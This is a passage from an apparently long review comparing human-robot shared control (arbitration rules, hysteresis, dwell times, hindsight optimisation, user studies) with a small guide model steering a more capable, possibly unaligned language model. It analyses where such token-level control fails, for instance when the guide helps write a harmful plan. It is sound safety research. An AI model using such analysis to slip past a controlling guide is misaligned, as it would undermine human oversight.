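| 0 | 0.2% | almost 0 | 2 tokens |
| 0.5 | 7.5% | almost 0 | 4 tokens |
| 0.9 | 63% | 0.6% | 20 tokens |
| 0.99 | 96% | 61% | 200 tokens |

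Changing plans can improve an answer, for instance when it starts to give instructions and then breaks off to refuse, but changing back and forth every few tokens ruins the text.

But coherence does not make the text safe. At *s* = 1, the first token determines the plan, so the whole answer follows the large model's plan with probability α. If that plan is harmful, the guide will help write it. This is equivalent to picking one model at random to write the whole answer, so the expected harm is a weighted average of the two models' harm. A guide that is good at continuing another model's text may therefore be poor at steering it away from harm.

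The size of *s* for real models is unclear, but several experiments suggest that models can use text they did not write. In *Reasoning Relay* (2025), models could often continue the unfinished reasoning of a stronger model from the same family. *Reasoning that Travels* (2026) reports that longer portions of another model's reasoning help more, although on some hard tasks a model that had to answer immediately gained little until it had seen most of the reasoning. *Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (2025) tested whether 15 models could recover from misleading reasoning inserted into their own, and found that optimising for standard benchmarks does not ensure this ability. These experiments give models whole stretches of text, so they don't measure *s* for models that alternate token by token.

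Studies have found that averaging token probabilities can help or hurt. According to *Rethinking LLM Ensembling from the Perspective of Mixture Models* (2026), earlier work often found that averaging outperforms a single model, which would be surprising if the models constantly disrupted each other. But Chan and colleagues tested two averaging methods on pairs of models with quite different accuracies, and both generally scored below the average of the two models. Mixed plans could explain the low scores, but so could a tokenization problem described in *When to Ensemble* (2025). Different models split the same word into different tokens, which can spread its probability so that no token is clearly the most likely.

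### Corrections that arrive late

Two controllers can also fail while pursuing the same goal, if both react to old information. Let *x* be a vehicle's distance from the centre of its lane. At each step, a controller with gain *K* subtracts *K* times the error from one step earlier:

$$x(t+1) = x(t) - K\,x(t-1)$$

Trying a solution of the form $x(t)=\lambda^t$ gives $\lambda^2 - \lambda + K = 0$, and so

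$$\lambda = \frac{1 \pm \sqrt{1-4K}}{2}$$

The error dies out if both values of λ have magnitude below 1. When 0 < *K* ≤ 1/4, both values lie between 0 and 1, and the error eventually fades without oscillating. When *K* > 1/4, they are complex with magnitude √*K*, and the vehicle swings from side to side. The swings shrink if *K* is below 1 and grow if it is above 1. The system is therefore stable only for 0 < *K* < 1.

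A person or a robot correcting alone with a gain of 0.6 is safely within this range. If both corrections take full effect, the gains add up to 1.2. Starting from an error of 1 metre at steps 0 and 1, the vehicle's position in metres is then:

| Step | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One controller, *K* = 0.6 | 0.40 | −0.20 | −0.44 | −0.32 | −0.06 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
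| Both added, *K* = 1.2 | −0.20 | −1.40 | −1.16 | 0.52 | 1.91 | 1.29 | −1.01 | −2.55 |

Weights that sum to one prevent this failure. The blended gain is (1 − α) × 0.6 + α × 0.6 = 0.6. If the two gains differ, the blended gain lies between them.

On a steering wheel, however, forces do add. In haptic shared control, a motor turns the wheel the driver is holding, so the driver can feel the machine's steering force and push against it. *Adaptive driver-automation shared steering control via forearm surface electromyography measurement* (2020) describes a motor system that can deliver 70 newton-metres of torque, but its designers limited the guidance to 5 newton-metres so that the driver could always overrule it. In the lane example, limiting one controller's correction would stop the swings from growing indefinitely but wouldn't end them, because the full gain of 1.2 would still apply to small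 errors.

A driver and a haptic steering system can also disagree about where to go. *Model-based Evaluation of Driver Control Workloads in Haptic-based Driver Assistance Systems* (2022) distinguishes a conflict over the planned manoeuvre from a conflict over the path for carrying it out, and simulates the effort each requires of the driver. *Modeling and analysis of driver behavior under shared control* (2020) notes that a conflict between the driver's torque and the system's can feel intrusive.

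One response is for the automation to detect the disagreement and give way. *Haptic Shared Control in Steering Operation Based on Cooperative Status* (2015) uses the driver's torque, the automation's torque and the car's sideways speed to estimate who is leading and whether their intentions agree. A lane-keeping system that used these estimates let drivers change lanes smoothly. In simulations for *Modulation of Control Authority in Adaptive Haptic Shared Control Paradigms* (2020), the automation gives way when the driver's steering is enough to avoid an obstacle and takes over when it isn't. Because both designs make authority depend on the situation, they can oscillate in a new way.

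### Rapid switching at a threshold

Suppose a person is driving a vehicle towards a wall, and a robot takes over whenever the vehicle is less than 10 centimetres away. The person moves it 2 centimetres closer at each step, and the robot moves it 2 centimetres back. The distance goes 11, 9, 11, 9, and control switches between them at every step, which engineers call chattering.

Noise alone can cause chattering. Gan and colleagues use a threshold of 0.4 for the large model's top probability. If that probability is 0.41, 0.39, 0.42, 0.38 and 0.41 on five successive tokens, control changes four times, although the large model is about equally uncertain throughout. *Eureka* (2026) describes the same problem in software that switches between two arrangements of AI agents, and uses two thresholds instead of one.

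This remedy, called hysteresis, uses separate thresholds for taking control and giving it back. For example, the guide could take over when the probability falls below 0.35 and give control back only when it rises above 0.45. Between those thresholds, whichever policy has control keeps it, so control would not change over these five tokens. If the true value is steady and each estimate is off by at most ε, two estimates can differ by at most 2ε, so a gap wider than that stops noise from causing repeated switches.

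Hysteresis does not stop the oscillation when the two policies really disagree. If the robot gives back control only beyond 16 centimetres from the wall, its distance in centimetres goes 11, 9, 11, 13, 15, 17, 15, 13, 11, 9. Control changes every four steps instead of every step, but the distance varies by 8 centimetres instead of 2.

Another remedy is a minimum dwell time, a period after each switch during which no further switch may happen. This helps because switching can make a system unstable even if every controller in it is stable. In an invented system with two errors, *p* and *q*, controller A sets the new *p* to 3*q* and the new *q* to 0, while controller B sets the new *q* to 3*p* and the new *p* to 0. Starting from (1, 1), controller A alone gives (3, 0) and then (0, 0), and controller B alone also brings both errors to zero in two steps. But alternating between them gives (3,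 0), (0, 9), (27, 0), (0, 81), and the growth continues. Blending them with equal weights that sum to one also fails, because both errors grow by half at every step. If each controller must stay in charge for at least two steps, both errors reach zero.

This is an instance of a general theorem by Geromel and Colaneri, which *Adaptive Control* (2024) sets out. For any finite set of stable linear systems, some minimum dwell time guarantees that switching among them is stable. Intuitively, each controller runs long enough to undo any temporary growth it causes. Morse and Hespanha loosened this requirement to an average dwell time, which allows some quick switches as long as they are rare enough overall. *A general stability criterion for switched linear systems* (2009) extends such results to cases where some of the systems are unstable on their own.

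A fixed dwell time may leave the wrong controller in charge until a switch is allowed. *Robust output stabilization* (2009) prefers hysteresis for this reason, since a system's output can drift out of the intended range during the wait. For a guide and a large model, a sensible compromise would be to apply the dwell time in one direction only. The guide could step in at any moment but would then have to keep control for, say, 16 tokens, which would allow at most two changes in any 17 tokens.

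### Whether language models oscillate

No published experiment appears to have measured oscillation between two opposed language models that take turns at individual tokens. *MixReasoning* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest token-level evidence, using a single model with a detailed and a concise mode of reasoning. The system switches to the detailed mode when the model's average confidence over the last 16 tokens falls below one threshold, and returns to the concise mode when it rises above a higher one. It must stay in each mode for at least 16 tokens. On entering the detailed mode, it also deletes and rewrites the last 16 tokens, whereas a robot arm can't undo movements it has already made.

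When Lu and colleagues based the decision on single tokens, performance fell, which they attribute to unstable switching that broke up coherent stretches of reasoning. This is plausible, but the same setting controls the averaging window, the minimum stay and the number of tokens rewritten. Reducing it to one token removes all three safeguards, so we can't tell from the comparison which of them mattered. With the safeguards in place, an 8-billion-parameter model switched about 66 times per competition-mathematics solution, or roughly once every 134 tokens, given an average length of 8,873 tokens.

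Frequent switching isn't necessarily harmful. On those competition problems, the detailed mode alone solved 64.7% and the concise mode 30.0%. Switching at random positions solved 43.7%, only slightly below the midpoint, and switching by confidence solved 67.3%.

In *AgentCollab*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured what they call oscillatory switching between steps of a longer task, such as a web search. A small model did most of the work, and a large one took over for a limited number of steps when the small one reported no progress. With takeovers of fixed length, the model in charge changed at 49.6% of possible points, about as often as if a coin toss had chosen the model for each step. When repeated failures led to longer takeovers, the rate fell to 45.1% and accuracy rose from 32.5% to 33.9%. That gain is about four of the 289 questions, and the longer takeovers also gave the stronger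 model more time, so it is weak evidence that oscillation had lowered accuracy. The two models also had the same goal, unlike an aligned policy paired with an unaligned one.

In the same experiments, accuracy fell from 33.9% to 31.8% when the system checked for progress every five steps instead of every step, because the small model spent longer on unproductive work before the system responded.

A single language model can oscillate when its output replaces its input. In *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026), a model repeatedly paraphrased a text, with each version replacing the last, and tended to return to the same state every second round. The model showed little of this repetition when it instead continued the text and the system kept everything written so far. Ordinary generation also continues a text and keeps what came before, which is some reason to expect less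 oscillation from it.

A guide and a large model might therefore chatter as a person and a robot can, but this is a conjecture. The guide would have to make the text look safe enough for control to return to the large model, which would then have to go back to its own plan soon afterwards. If the large model follows the guide's wording instead, the cycle stops after one intervention. Correction may also come late if the guide waits for visible harm. Both models read every token immediately, but harm may become recognisable only several tokens after the choice that led to it. Researchers have measured a rise in interventions after bad guidance, which is a feedback effect but need not involve alternation. To test for chattering, an experimenter could record which model chose each token, count the reversals, and see whether they become rarer as the gap between two thresholds widens.

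## How much authority to cede: the theory

Hysteresis and dwell times stop chatter around a threshold, but a designer still has to choose the threshold. Expected loss is a simple starting point.

### The break-even error rate

Suppose that ceding a decision to the capable policy saves *s* when that policy is right and costs *c* when it is wrong, compared with leaving the decision to the person or guide. If the capable policy is wrong with probability *e*, ceding gains on average

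$$(1-e)\,s - e\,c$$

This is positive only when

$$e < \frac{s}{s+c}$$

A designer who cedes authority only while the error rate is below 16% is therefore treating a mistake as 0.84/0.16 = 5.25 times as harmful as a success is useful. That threshold would be right if, for example, a correct takeover saved 4 seconds and a wrong one wasted 21.

The person's own mistakes are implicit in *s* and *c*. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) makes them explicit for failure detection. Its criterion uses the rates of misses and false alarms for both the human and the automation, the loss from each outcome, and how often failures happen. In an invented case, 1% of checks involve a real failure. A person misses 20% of failures and raises a false alarm in 1% of the other checks, while the automation misses 5% and raises false alarms in 4%. If the loss is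 1 for a false alarm and 10 for a miss, the person has the lower expected loss, at 0.030 per check against 0.045. If the loss for a miss is 50 and the error rates stay the same, the automation has the lower expected loss, at 0.065 against 0.110, so the error rates alone can't settle which should decide.

Language models often face very different penalties for errors during development. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models guess when uncertain because training and evaluation reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. On a test with no penalty for wrong answers, *c* is 0 and the break-even error rate is 100%, so a guess is always worthwhile. That is one reason not to treat a large model's readiness to answer as a sign that it is right.

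Since *c* is an average over all mistakes, a few terrible ones can dominate it. Suppose *s* is 1 and an ordinary mistake causes a loss of 5.25. If one mistake in a thousand is a catastrophe with a loss of 100,000, the average loss rises to about 105 and the break-even error rate falls from 16% to 0.94%. If the catastrophe's loss is a million, the break-even rate is 0.1%, and it approaches zero as that loss grows without limit.

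It is also harder to verify that an error rate is below a threshold when the threshold is low. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 16% takes 18 independent trials without a mistake, but showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000. Even 3,000 trials would reveal almost nothing about catastrophes. With an error rate of 0.1% and one catastrophe per thousand mistakes, a catastrophe happens once in a million decisions, so the designer has to estimate its frequency and severity by argument rather than from trials.

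For text, it matters whether the error rate is per answer or per token. If an answer has 500 tokens, each of which could independently ruin it, keeping the risk for the whole answer below 1% requires an error rate of about 1 in 50,000 per token.

### When partial authority makes sense

The break-even rule gives an all-or-nothing answer. An intermediate α is better only if going halfway towards a wrong action does less than half the harm. Suppose the loss grows with the square of the distance between the executed command and the right one, and mistakes in the robot's favour count *k* times as much as mistakes in the person's. Either the robot's command is right, with probability 1 − *e*, or the person's is. The expected loss is then proportional to

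$$(1-e)(1-\alpha)^2 + k\,e\,\alpha^2$$

and the best weight is

$$\alpha = \frac{1-e}{(1-e)+k\,e}$$

With *k* = 1, α is the probability that the robot is right, which reasonably justifies letting authority rise with confidence. For any *k*, this smooth rule gives α = 0.5 at the error rate where the break-even rule switches, which is 16% when *k* = 5.25. But the smooth rule assumes that intermediate actions are acceptable, and in the corridor with the obstacle they weren't.

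A probability mixture of tokens is a lottery between two models, so its expected cost at any one step is a straight line in α. The lowest point of a straight line is at one of its ends. If each possible token has a known expected cost, then, the best mixture weight for a single step is 0 or 1, and the theory favours switching over mixing. (The argument does not cover multiplying probabilities.)

### Fixed, timid and aggressive rules

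Few robotics papers derive α from costs, although blending is common. *Shared Control/Autonomy* (Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues, 2026) reports that 32 of the 195 papers it reviewed from 2020 to 2024 blend inputs. According to *A General Arbitration Model for Robust Human-Robot Shared Control* (Li, Bowman and Zhang, 2020), researchers have mostly chosen arbitration rules by intuition, and some of the rules contradict each other.

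The simplest choice is a constant. One rule that Zhou and colleagues tested sets α to 0.5 whenever the user touches the gamepad and to 1 otherwise. If the user's and the policy's commands are equal and opposite, they cancel and the arm stops. In simulation, where one of the tasks required users to push steadily against the robot's policy, people with the fixed blend succeeded 44.0% of the time, the same rate as people working unaided.

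Dragan and Srinivasa made α depend on the robot's confidence, which they defined by distance:

$$\text{conf} = \max\left(0,\; 1-\frac{d}{D}\right)$$

Here *d* is the distance from the user's current position to the target that the robot has predicted, and *D* is the distance beyond which confidence is zero. Their timid rule raises α with confidence up to a ceiling, so the person always keeps some control. Their aggressive rule hands control to the robot as soon as confidence passes a minimum. With *D* at 50 centimetres, a ceiling of 0.6 and a takeover point of 0.3, the two rules give:

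| Distance to target (cm) | Confidence | Timid α | Aggressive α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 30 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1 |

This confidence measures closeness, not the probability of being right, so a designer can't compare it with a break-even error rate. A hand that passes a near object on its way to a farther one produces high confidence in the wrong target. Dragan and Srinivasa created that situation in their experiment by asking people to reach for the farther of two objects.

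*Assistive Teleoperation* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2012) says it is an open question how timid or aggressive a robot's help should be. It also points out that aggressive help can spoil the data a robot learns from. A robot can learn from a user's movements how that user approaches things, but if it takes over and heads the wrong way, it records the user struggling against it instead. Timid help avoids this problem but is not enough on hard tasks. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) uses a rule between the two. The robot gets authority only above a confidence threshold, its share then grows linearly with confidence, and the user always keeps a minimum share.

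Distance-based rules usually give the robot more authority as it approaches the target, because its guess about the goal is then more likely to be right. Li and colleagues argue that the robot's execution becomes less reliable over the same stretch, since an error of two centimetres hardly matters from far away but ruins the final grasp. They therefore multiply two confidences:

$$\alpha = \text{conf}_{\text{intent}} \times \text{conf}_{\text{autonomy}}$$

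Confidence about the goal rises during the approach while confidence in execution falls, so α, their product, peaks partway. For example, if the two confidences were 0.2 and 1.0 far away, 0.8 and 0.8 in the middle, and 1.0 and 0.1 close up, α would be 0.2, 0.64 and 0.1.

Li and colleagues compared this rule with others in simulations of an arm reaching for bolts. When the robot's estimate of a bolt's position was off, the rule that kept increasing the robot's authority succeeded less than 20% of the time, because the arm got stuck at the wrong spot. Two rules that returned control to the person near the target always succeeded, except when the robot had spent ten seconds heading for the wrong bolt. But the simulated person always steered towards the right bolt, which favoured any rule that let the person finish.

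### Rules based on agreement

Another approach is to compare the two commands directly. In Zhou and colleagues' version, θ is the angle between them and

$$\alpha = \frac{1}{1+e^{-6\cos\theta}}$$

The robot's weight is 0.998 when the commands point the same way, 0.5 when they are at right angles and 0.002 when they are opposite. The weight matters only when the commands differ. A user can take almost full control by pushing in the opposite direction to the robot's command. The rule is weakest when the commands partly disagree. At right angles it blends them equally, which Zhou and colleagues acknowledge can run an object into an obstacle. They also tested a rule that gives the person full control at any touch of the gamepad. They call this takeover, and it is the reverse of Dragan and Srinivasa's aggressive rule, in which the robot takes over.

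Du and colleagues combine agreement with confidence. Let *i* be the confidence about the user's intent, *r* the confidence in the robot's ability, and δ the disagreement, which runs from 0 for the same direction to 1 for opposite directions. Then

$$\alpha = \sigma\big[\kappa\,(i\,r-\tau)-\delta\big]$$

where σ is the S-shaped logistic function, τ sets the midpoint and κ the steepness. Because δ is never more than 1, even total opposition from the person divides the robot's odds of control by at most 2.7. With κ = 10, τ = 0.5 and both confidences at 0.9 (invented values), α is 0.96 when the two agree and still 0.89 when the person pushes the opposite way. With those settings, a confident robot that is wrong would easily overpower the person. Under Zhou and colleagues' formula it would give way.

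*BlenDAgger* (2026) uses shared control to collect corrections for training a robot. It shifts authority to the person when the person's and robot's actions diverge, the robot's policy is uncertain, or the person pushes hard. It also smooths α over time so that people can react to the change. In *Learning to Arbitrate Human and Robot Control using Disagreement between Sub-Policies* (2021), the robot learns its rule for sharing control by trial and error. Adding a reward for agreeing with the user led to more successes and fewer collisions for every type of simulated user.

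A single α may also be too crude. When the hand is almost in place, a distance-based rule gives the robot nearly all the control, including over rotation, which the user may not have started to adjust. *Dimension-Specific Shared Autonomy for Handling Disagreement in Telemanipulation* (Bowman and Zhang, 2023) therefore sets a separate α for each of the six dimensions of motion, based on the disagreement in that dimension and an estimate of the user's willingness to accept help. Text has no such dimensions, but a system could use different weights for different kinds of token, such as a low α for the opening words of an answer and a high one for figures.

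One way to measure agreement between two language models is to add up the smaller of their two probabilities for each token. For the earlier pair of models choosing between comply, refuse and hedge, the overlap is 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.4. A rule could cede authority when the overlap is high and withdraw it when it is low. But a small model's predictions also differ when it lacks the relevant fact, and then the guide should not override the more capable model. Dragan and Srinivasa concluded from their user study that arbitration should depend on the robot's confidence in the user as well as in itself. For text, this would be confidence in the guide, as in Zhu and colleagues' method.

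### Helping before the goal is known

Rules that wait for a confident prediction may give little help. Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, found that a system of this kind helped people pick up food with a fork only 31% of the time, and took 29.4 seconds on average to start. Their alternative does without a single predicted goal and without α. It repeats the following steps many times a second:

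1. For each possible goal *g*, the system has a value function V<sub>g</sub>(*x*), the lowest cost of reaching *g* from the current state *x*.
2. The person makes an input *u*. The system calculates how likely that input would be for each goal, using $p(u\mid x,g)=e^{V_g(x)-Q^u_g(x,u)}$, where $Q^u_g$ is the cost of starting with *u* and then continuing in the best way. Inputs that waste effort for a goal are unlikely to come from someone who has that goal.
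3. Bayes' rule multiplies each goal's probability by this likelihood, and the system rescales the results to add up to 1.
4. For each possible robot action *a*, the system works out Q<sub>g</sub>(*x*, *u*, *a*), the cost of that action plus the lowest cost of reaching *g* afterwards. It then picks the action with the lowest average over the goals:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \sum_g p(g)\,Q_g(x,u,a)$$

Hindsight optimisation is named for its last step, which plans for each goal as if the system had known that goal all along. The break-even rule is a special case with two goals and a choice between acting and not acting.

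Suppose two cups are each 50 centimetres from a robot hand, both 40 centimetres ahead, with one 30 centimetres to the left and the other 30 to the right. The robot can move 10 centimetres and should minimize the distance still to go. At first, the person is equally likely to want either cup. Then the person pushes left. If someone who wants the left cup is four times as likely to push left as someone who wants the right cup, the probabilities become 80% for the left cup and 20% for the right.

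| Robot's move | To left cup (cm) | To right cup (cm) | Average at 50:50 | Average at 80:20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay still | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Straight ahead | 42.4 | 42.4 | 42.4 | 42.4 |
| Towards left cup | 40.0 | 48.2 | 44.1 | 41.6 |

Before the push, the robot moves straight ahead, since that helps with either cup. After the push, heading for the left cup is better. A system that waits for 90% confidence would do nothing until a second push brought the probability to 94%.

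If the robot can move in any direction, the best small step is the sum of two arrows, one towards each cup, each weighted by that cup's probability. The forward part is 0.8 whatever the probabilities are, and the sideways part is 0.6 times the difference between them. The robot can therefore start moving forward immediately, since both goals require it, and only its sideways movement depends on its confidence. If the cups were directly to the left and right and equally likely, the two arrows would cancel, and the robot would have no useful move until the person gave a hint.

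Unlike blending, the method also evaluates the action the robot will carry out. In the corridor, hitting the obstacle incurs a large penalty whichever side the person prefers, so the robot would avoid it. This works only if the cost function penalizes collisions, and the simple one in Javdani and colleagues' experiments did not. Users in those experiments finished faster with the method than with blending but didn't always prefer it.

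### What hindsight optimisation assumes

An exact solution would choose a single plan that accounts for uncertainty about the goal. Hindsight optimisation allows a separate best plan for each goal, so its estimate of the cost is never higher than the true minimum and is often too low. This amounts to assuming that all uncertainty will vanish after the next step, so the system never acts in order to find out what the person wants. Javdani and colleagues accept this because a person at a joystick supplies information continuously, and earlier work suggests that people get frustrated when a machine keeps questioning them.

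*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) agrees that the assumption is optimistic in general, but proves that it holds exactly under fairly mild conditions. If the person and the robot can each work out the same unambiguous match between goals and actions, one action reveals the goal. Where the match is ambiguous, a robot can deliberately seek information. The method in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) searches ahead for actions that advance the task and lead to a point where people with different goals would act differently.

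The list of goals is a more serious limitation. *On Optimizing Interventions in Shared Autonomy* notes that methods of this type assume the system knows the possible goals, the user's policy and how the environment behaves, which is often untrue in practice. If the real goal is missing from the list, Bayes' rule still divides all the probability among the listed goals, and the robot may become confident in one of them.

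### Applying it to text

Nobody appears to have applied hindsight optimisation to a guide and a large model, so this is an extrapolation. The hidden goal would be the kind of answer the user needs. The large model could write freely wherever all acceptable answers require the same content. In the problem about selling eggs, an answer can be brief or chatty, but every correct one depends on 16 − 3 − 4 = 9, so the guide need not affect the arithmetic. The answers have to agree in content rather than in tokens, because "9" and "nine" are different tokens with the same meaning.

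Suppose someone asks how much paracetamol to give for a fever without mentioning the patient's age. The system puts the probability that the patient is a child at 5%, and the costs, which are invented, are:

| Next sentence | Adult | Child | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the adult dose | 0 | 100 | 5 |
| Ask the patient's age | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Give advice that applies to both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

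The large model would begin with the general advice, which is sensible. But once the useful advice runs out, each further general sentence is padding, with a penalty of, say, 0.5. Hindsight optimisation would still choose padding over the question, because it assumes that the patient's age will be known by the next sentence. That assumption is roughly true when the user is steering with a joystick, but it is false in the middle of an answer, because the user supplies nothing until the answer ends. A version for text would have to include the value of the information that questions bring.

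The update in the third step would also need care. Javdani and colleagues count only the person's inputs as evidence. They leave out the robot's movements, which would otherwise make the system more confident in whatever it already rated likely. With language models, the text so far comes from both models. If the large model wrote "for an adult" and the system updated on those words, it would be treating its own guess as evidence about the patient.

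The biggest gap is the value function. For a robot arm, Javdani and colleagues could calculate it for each goal from distances. A guide supplies probabilities for the next token, which show what it would be likely to write but not how much worse a different choice would be. If it gives "comply" a probability of 0.10, complying might be disastrous or only slightly worse than refusing.

The ratio of the guide's probabilities to those of its own base version is an incomplete substitute for the values that hindsight optimisation needs. It partly reflects future reward, but it gives only one value for each token, and hindsight optimisation needs one for each token under each goal. The scale is also unreliable. If alignment training cut the probabilities of a rude token and a dangerous one to a fifth of their original levels, both would score as equally bad.

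A system could instead estimate values by writing trial continuations. With 20 candidate tokens and ten continuations of 200 tokens for each, it would generate 40,000 tokens to choose a single token. It would also need a judge that could score every continuation under every goal, including the dangerous ones that a small model might not recognise.

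## User studies: speed, success and preference

For a robot arm that picks things up, an experimenter can measure both the saving and the loss in the break-even rule as time, in seconds. Dragan and Srinivasa did this in the experiment for which they designed their timid and aggressive rules. *Teleoperation with Intelligent and Customizable Interfaces* (Dragan, Srinivasa and Lee, 2013) gives the fullest account of the experiment.

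### Timid and aggressive help

Eight students, aged 18 to 28, used a two-armed robot called HERB to grasp an object on a table. All of them were familiar with robots or video games, but none had used this system. Software tracked each participant's body, and the robot's arm followed the pose of their arm. Two objects were always within reach, and the participant's goal was always the farther one.

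The experimenters varied three things. Help was either timid, so that the person always kept some control, or aggressive, so that the robot could take over. The target was either easy to reach or at the limit of what the interface allowed. The robot was either right about the goal, because the experimenters told it which object the person wanted, or wrong, because they had it assume that the person wanted the closest object. When it was wrong, it kept heading for that object until the person's input came closer to the correct one, so a participant could always correct it eventually.

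Each participant did all eight combinations once, in a balanced order, after three practice grasps without help. A grasp took about 28 seconds on average. Grasps took 22.9 seconds longer on hard tasks than on easy ones, 30.1 seconds longer when the robot was wrong than when it was right, and 19.4 seconds longer with aggressive help than with timid help. All three differences were statistically significant.

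These factors must interact, because subtracting half of each effect from the average would give an impossible time of −8 seconds for an easy grasp with timid help from a robot that was right. The largest interaction was between aggressiveness and correctness. Aggressive help was significantly slower than timid help when the robot was wrong. When the robot was right, the two took about the same time on easy tasks, and aggressive help was faster on hard ones.

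It was faster there for all eight participants. If the modes were equally fast, this would happen only once in 256 experiments, so the result is fairly solid despite the small sample. There is weaker evidence that difficulty changes how much aggressiveness matters when the robot is right rather than wrong (p = .11). Dragan and colleagues expected that effect to strengthen with more participants, but it could also have disappeared.

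### The 16% estimate

The 19.4-second penalty for aggressive help is an average over an experiment in which the robot was wrong half the time. An even split is good for measuring the effect of mistakes, but few people would use a robot that errs so often. Dragan and colleagues therefore warn against concluding that timid help is better overall. They estimate that aggressive help is faster overall if the robot is wrong in less than 16% of cases.

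The saving and the cost follow from these two figures. Let *s* be the time that aggressive help saves when the robot is right and *c* the time it loses when the robot is wrong, both compared with timid help. Then

$$\frac{c-s}{2}=19.4 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.84\,s=0.16\,c$$

which gives *s* ≈ 9 seconds and *c* ≈ 48 seconds. The average penalty then depends heavily on how often the robot is wrong:

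| Robot wrong | Aggressive help compared with timid |
|---|---|
| 0% of tasks | 9 seconds faster |
| 10% | 3 seconds faster |
| 16% | equal |
| 25% | 5 seconds slower |
| 50% | 19 seconds slower |

The estimate comes without a margin of error, and it is sensitive to both inputs. The threshold would be 23% if a mistake lost the user 30 seconds instead of 48, and 11% if the saving were 6 seconds instead of 9.

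The 16% threshold also averages over easy and hard tasks. Aggressive help saved almost no time on easy tasks, so nearly all of the saving came from hard ones and must have been about 18 seconds there. If mistakes add the same 48 seconds on both kinds of task, the break-even error rate is a little over a quarter on hard tasks and close to zero on easy ones. A designer who applied the 16% threshold everywhere would trust the robot too much on easy tasks and too little on hard ones.

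### What the participants preferred

Participants rated their preference between the aggressive and timid modes on a seven-point scale for each type of task. Preference correlated with speed at .66 across the 32 comparisons, so differences in time account for about 44% of the variation in preference. Everyone favoured aggressive help on hard tasks when the robot was right, and participants clearly preferred timid help when it was wrong. They split evenly on easy tasks when the robot was right. Some chose the timid mode even though it was slightly slower, because they felt more in control.

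Other participants had stronger preferences than their time savings would suggest. On hard tasks where the robot was wrong, some strongly preferred the timid mode, although it saved them less time than it saved others. When the robot was right, some strongly preferred aggressive help even when it saved them little time, and said they liked its precision. A threshold based on time alone therefore leaves out part of what people care about, and can err in either direction.

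Some participants followed the aggressive robot's movements without realising that they were no longer in control, because the robot was doing what they intended. Others said that after seeing the robot make a mistake, they did not trust the aggressive mode and could not tell from its motion whether it was right. Giving up control evidently feels very different depending on whether the person can see where the robot is going.

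### Two earlier studies that seemed to conflict

Before this experiment, the evidence on whether people like more autonomy was mixed. In *Assisted Teleoperation Strategies for Aggressively Controlling a Robot Arm with 2D Input* (You and Hauser, 2011), 22 novices steered a simulated arm around obstacles by clicking and dragging with a mouse, each using one of five control strategies. The most capable strategy was a motion planner that calculated a path around the obstacles in real time. It finished tasks twice as fast as any other strategy and got high ratings for safety, cooperativeness and overall satisfaction. *Cooperative motion planning for human-operated robots* (Hauser) reports that it also had a collision rate 12 times lower than basic control of the hand's position. But people using the obstacle-avoiding strategies felt noticeably less in control.

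Kim, Hazlett and colleagues (2010), in *On the Relationship between Autonomy, Performance, and Satisfaction*, studied ten people with spinal cord injuries, most of whom could not grasp any of the test objects without help. Over three weekly sessions of an hour or two, the participants used a robot arm to fetch six everyday objects from two shelves. One group steered the robot's hand directly. The other clicked on an object in a camera image, and the arm fetched it autonomously. Both groups then filled in a questionnaire about the device's effect on their lives, scored from −3 to +3. The manual group averaged 2.19 and the autonomous group 2.00.

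Dragan and Srinivasa overstate this work when they cite it as showing that users prefer direct control. No participant used both modes, so none could compare them. The gap of 0.19 is also small relative to the autonomous group's standard deviation of 0.67, and that group scored higher on the self-esteem questions. A safer reading is that autonomy made the work much easier without making people more satisfied.

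Satisfaction fell as the number of clicks a person needed rose, with a correlation of −0.90 in the autonomous group but only −0.30 in the manual group. Kim and colleagues conclude that people tolerate their own poor performance better than a machine's. That may be true, but with ten people split between two groups, one unusual participant could have produced much of the difference.

Dragan and Srinivasa attribute the two studies' different results to task difficulty. Steering an arm through clutter with a mouse is hard, and the planner halved the time it took. *How Autonomy Impacts Performance and Satisfaction* (Kim, Knudsen and colleagues, 2012), the later journal version of the other study, reports that the manual and autonomous groups had comparable completion times by the end, after the manual group improved markedly with practice. So people were satisfied with autonomy when it saved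 a lot of time, but when it saved little, they were no more satisfied with it than with manual control. This fits the HERB experiment, in which all eight participants wanted aggressive help on hard tasks but disagreed about it on easy ones.

The explanation is plausible, but the two earlier studies also differed in their participants, interfaces, tasks and the kind of autonomy they offered. Someone who relies on a caregiver for most things may value doing a task themselves more than a volunteer using a mouse would. In exit interviews, Kim and colleagues' participants said they could benefit from the robot's autonomy and also liked being in charge. Neither group had a mode that offered both. *SARI* (2022), a paper on robots that learn from repeated use, cites surveys in which disabled adults who operate assistive robots preferred shared control to full autonomy or full manual control.

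### Faster grasping, with less sense of control

With hindsight optimisation, the robot starts helping before it has inferred the person's goal, so the person feels its influence from the start. Javdani and colleagues compared this method with Dragan and Srinivasa's blending in two experiments.

In the first study, ten people with experience in robotics used a pair of joysticks to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup, once each with blending and once each with hindsight optimisation. They were significantly faster with hindsight optimisation and moved the joysticks less. The difference in time was largest where blending had been slowest, but this is partly to be expected, because an unusually slow trial tends to be slower than whichever trial it is compared with. The experiment can't show which method was more reliable, because the experimenters discarded failed grasps and had people repeat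 them. There were only two failures with each method.

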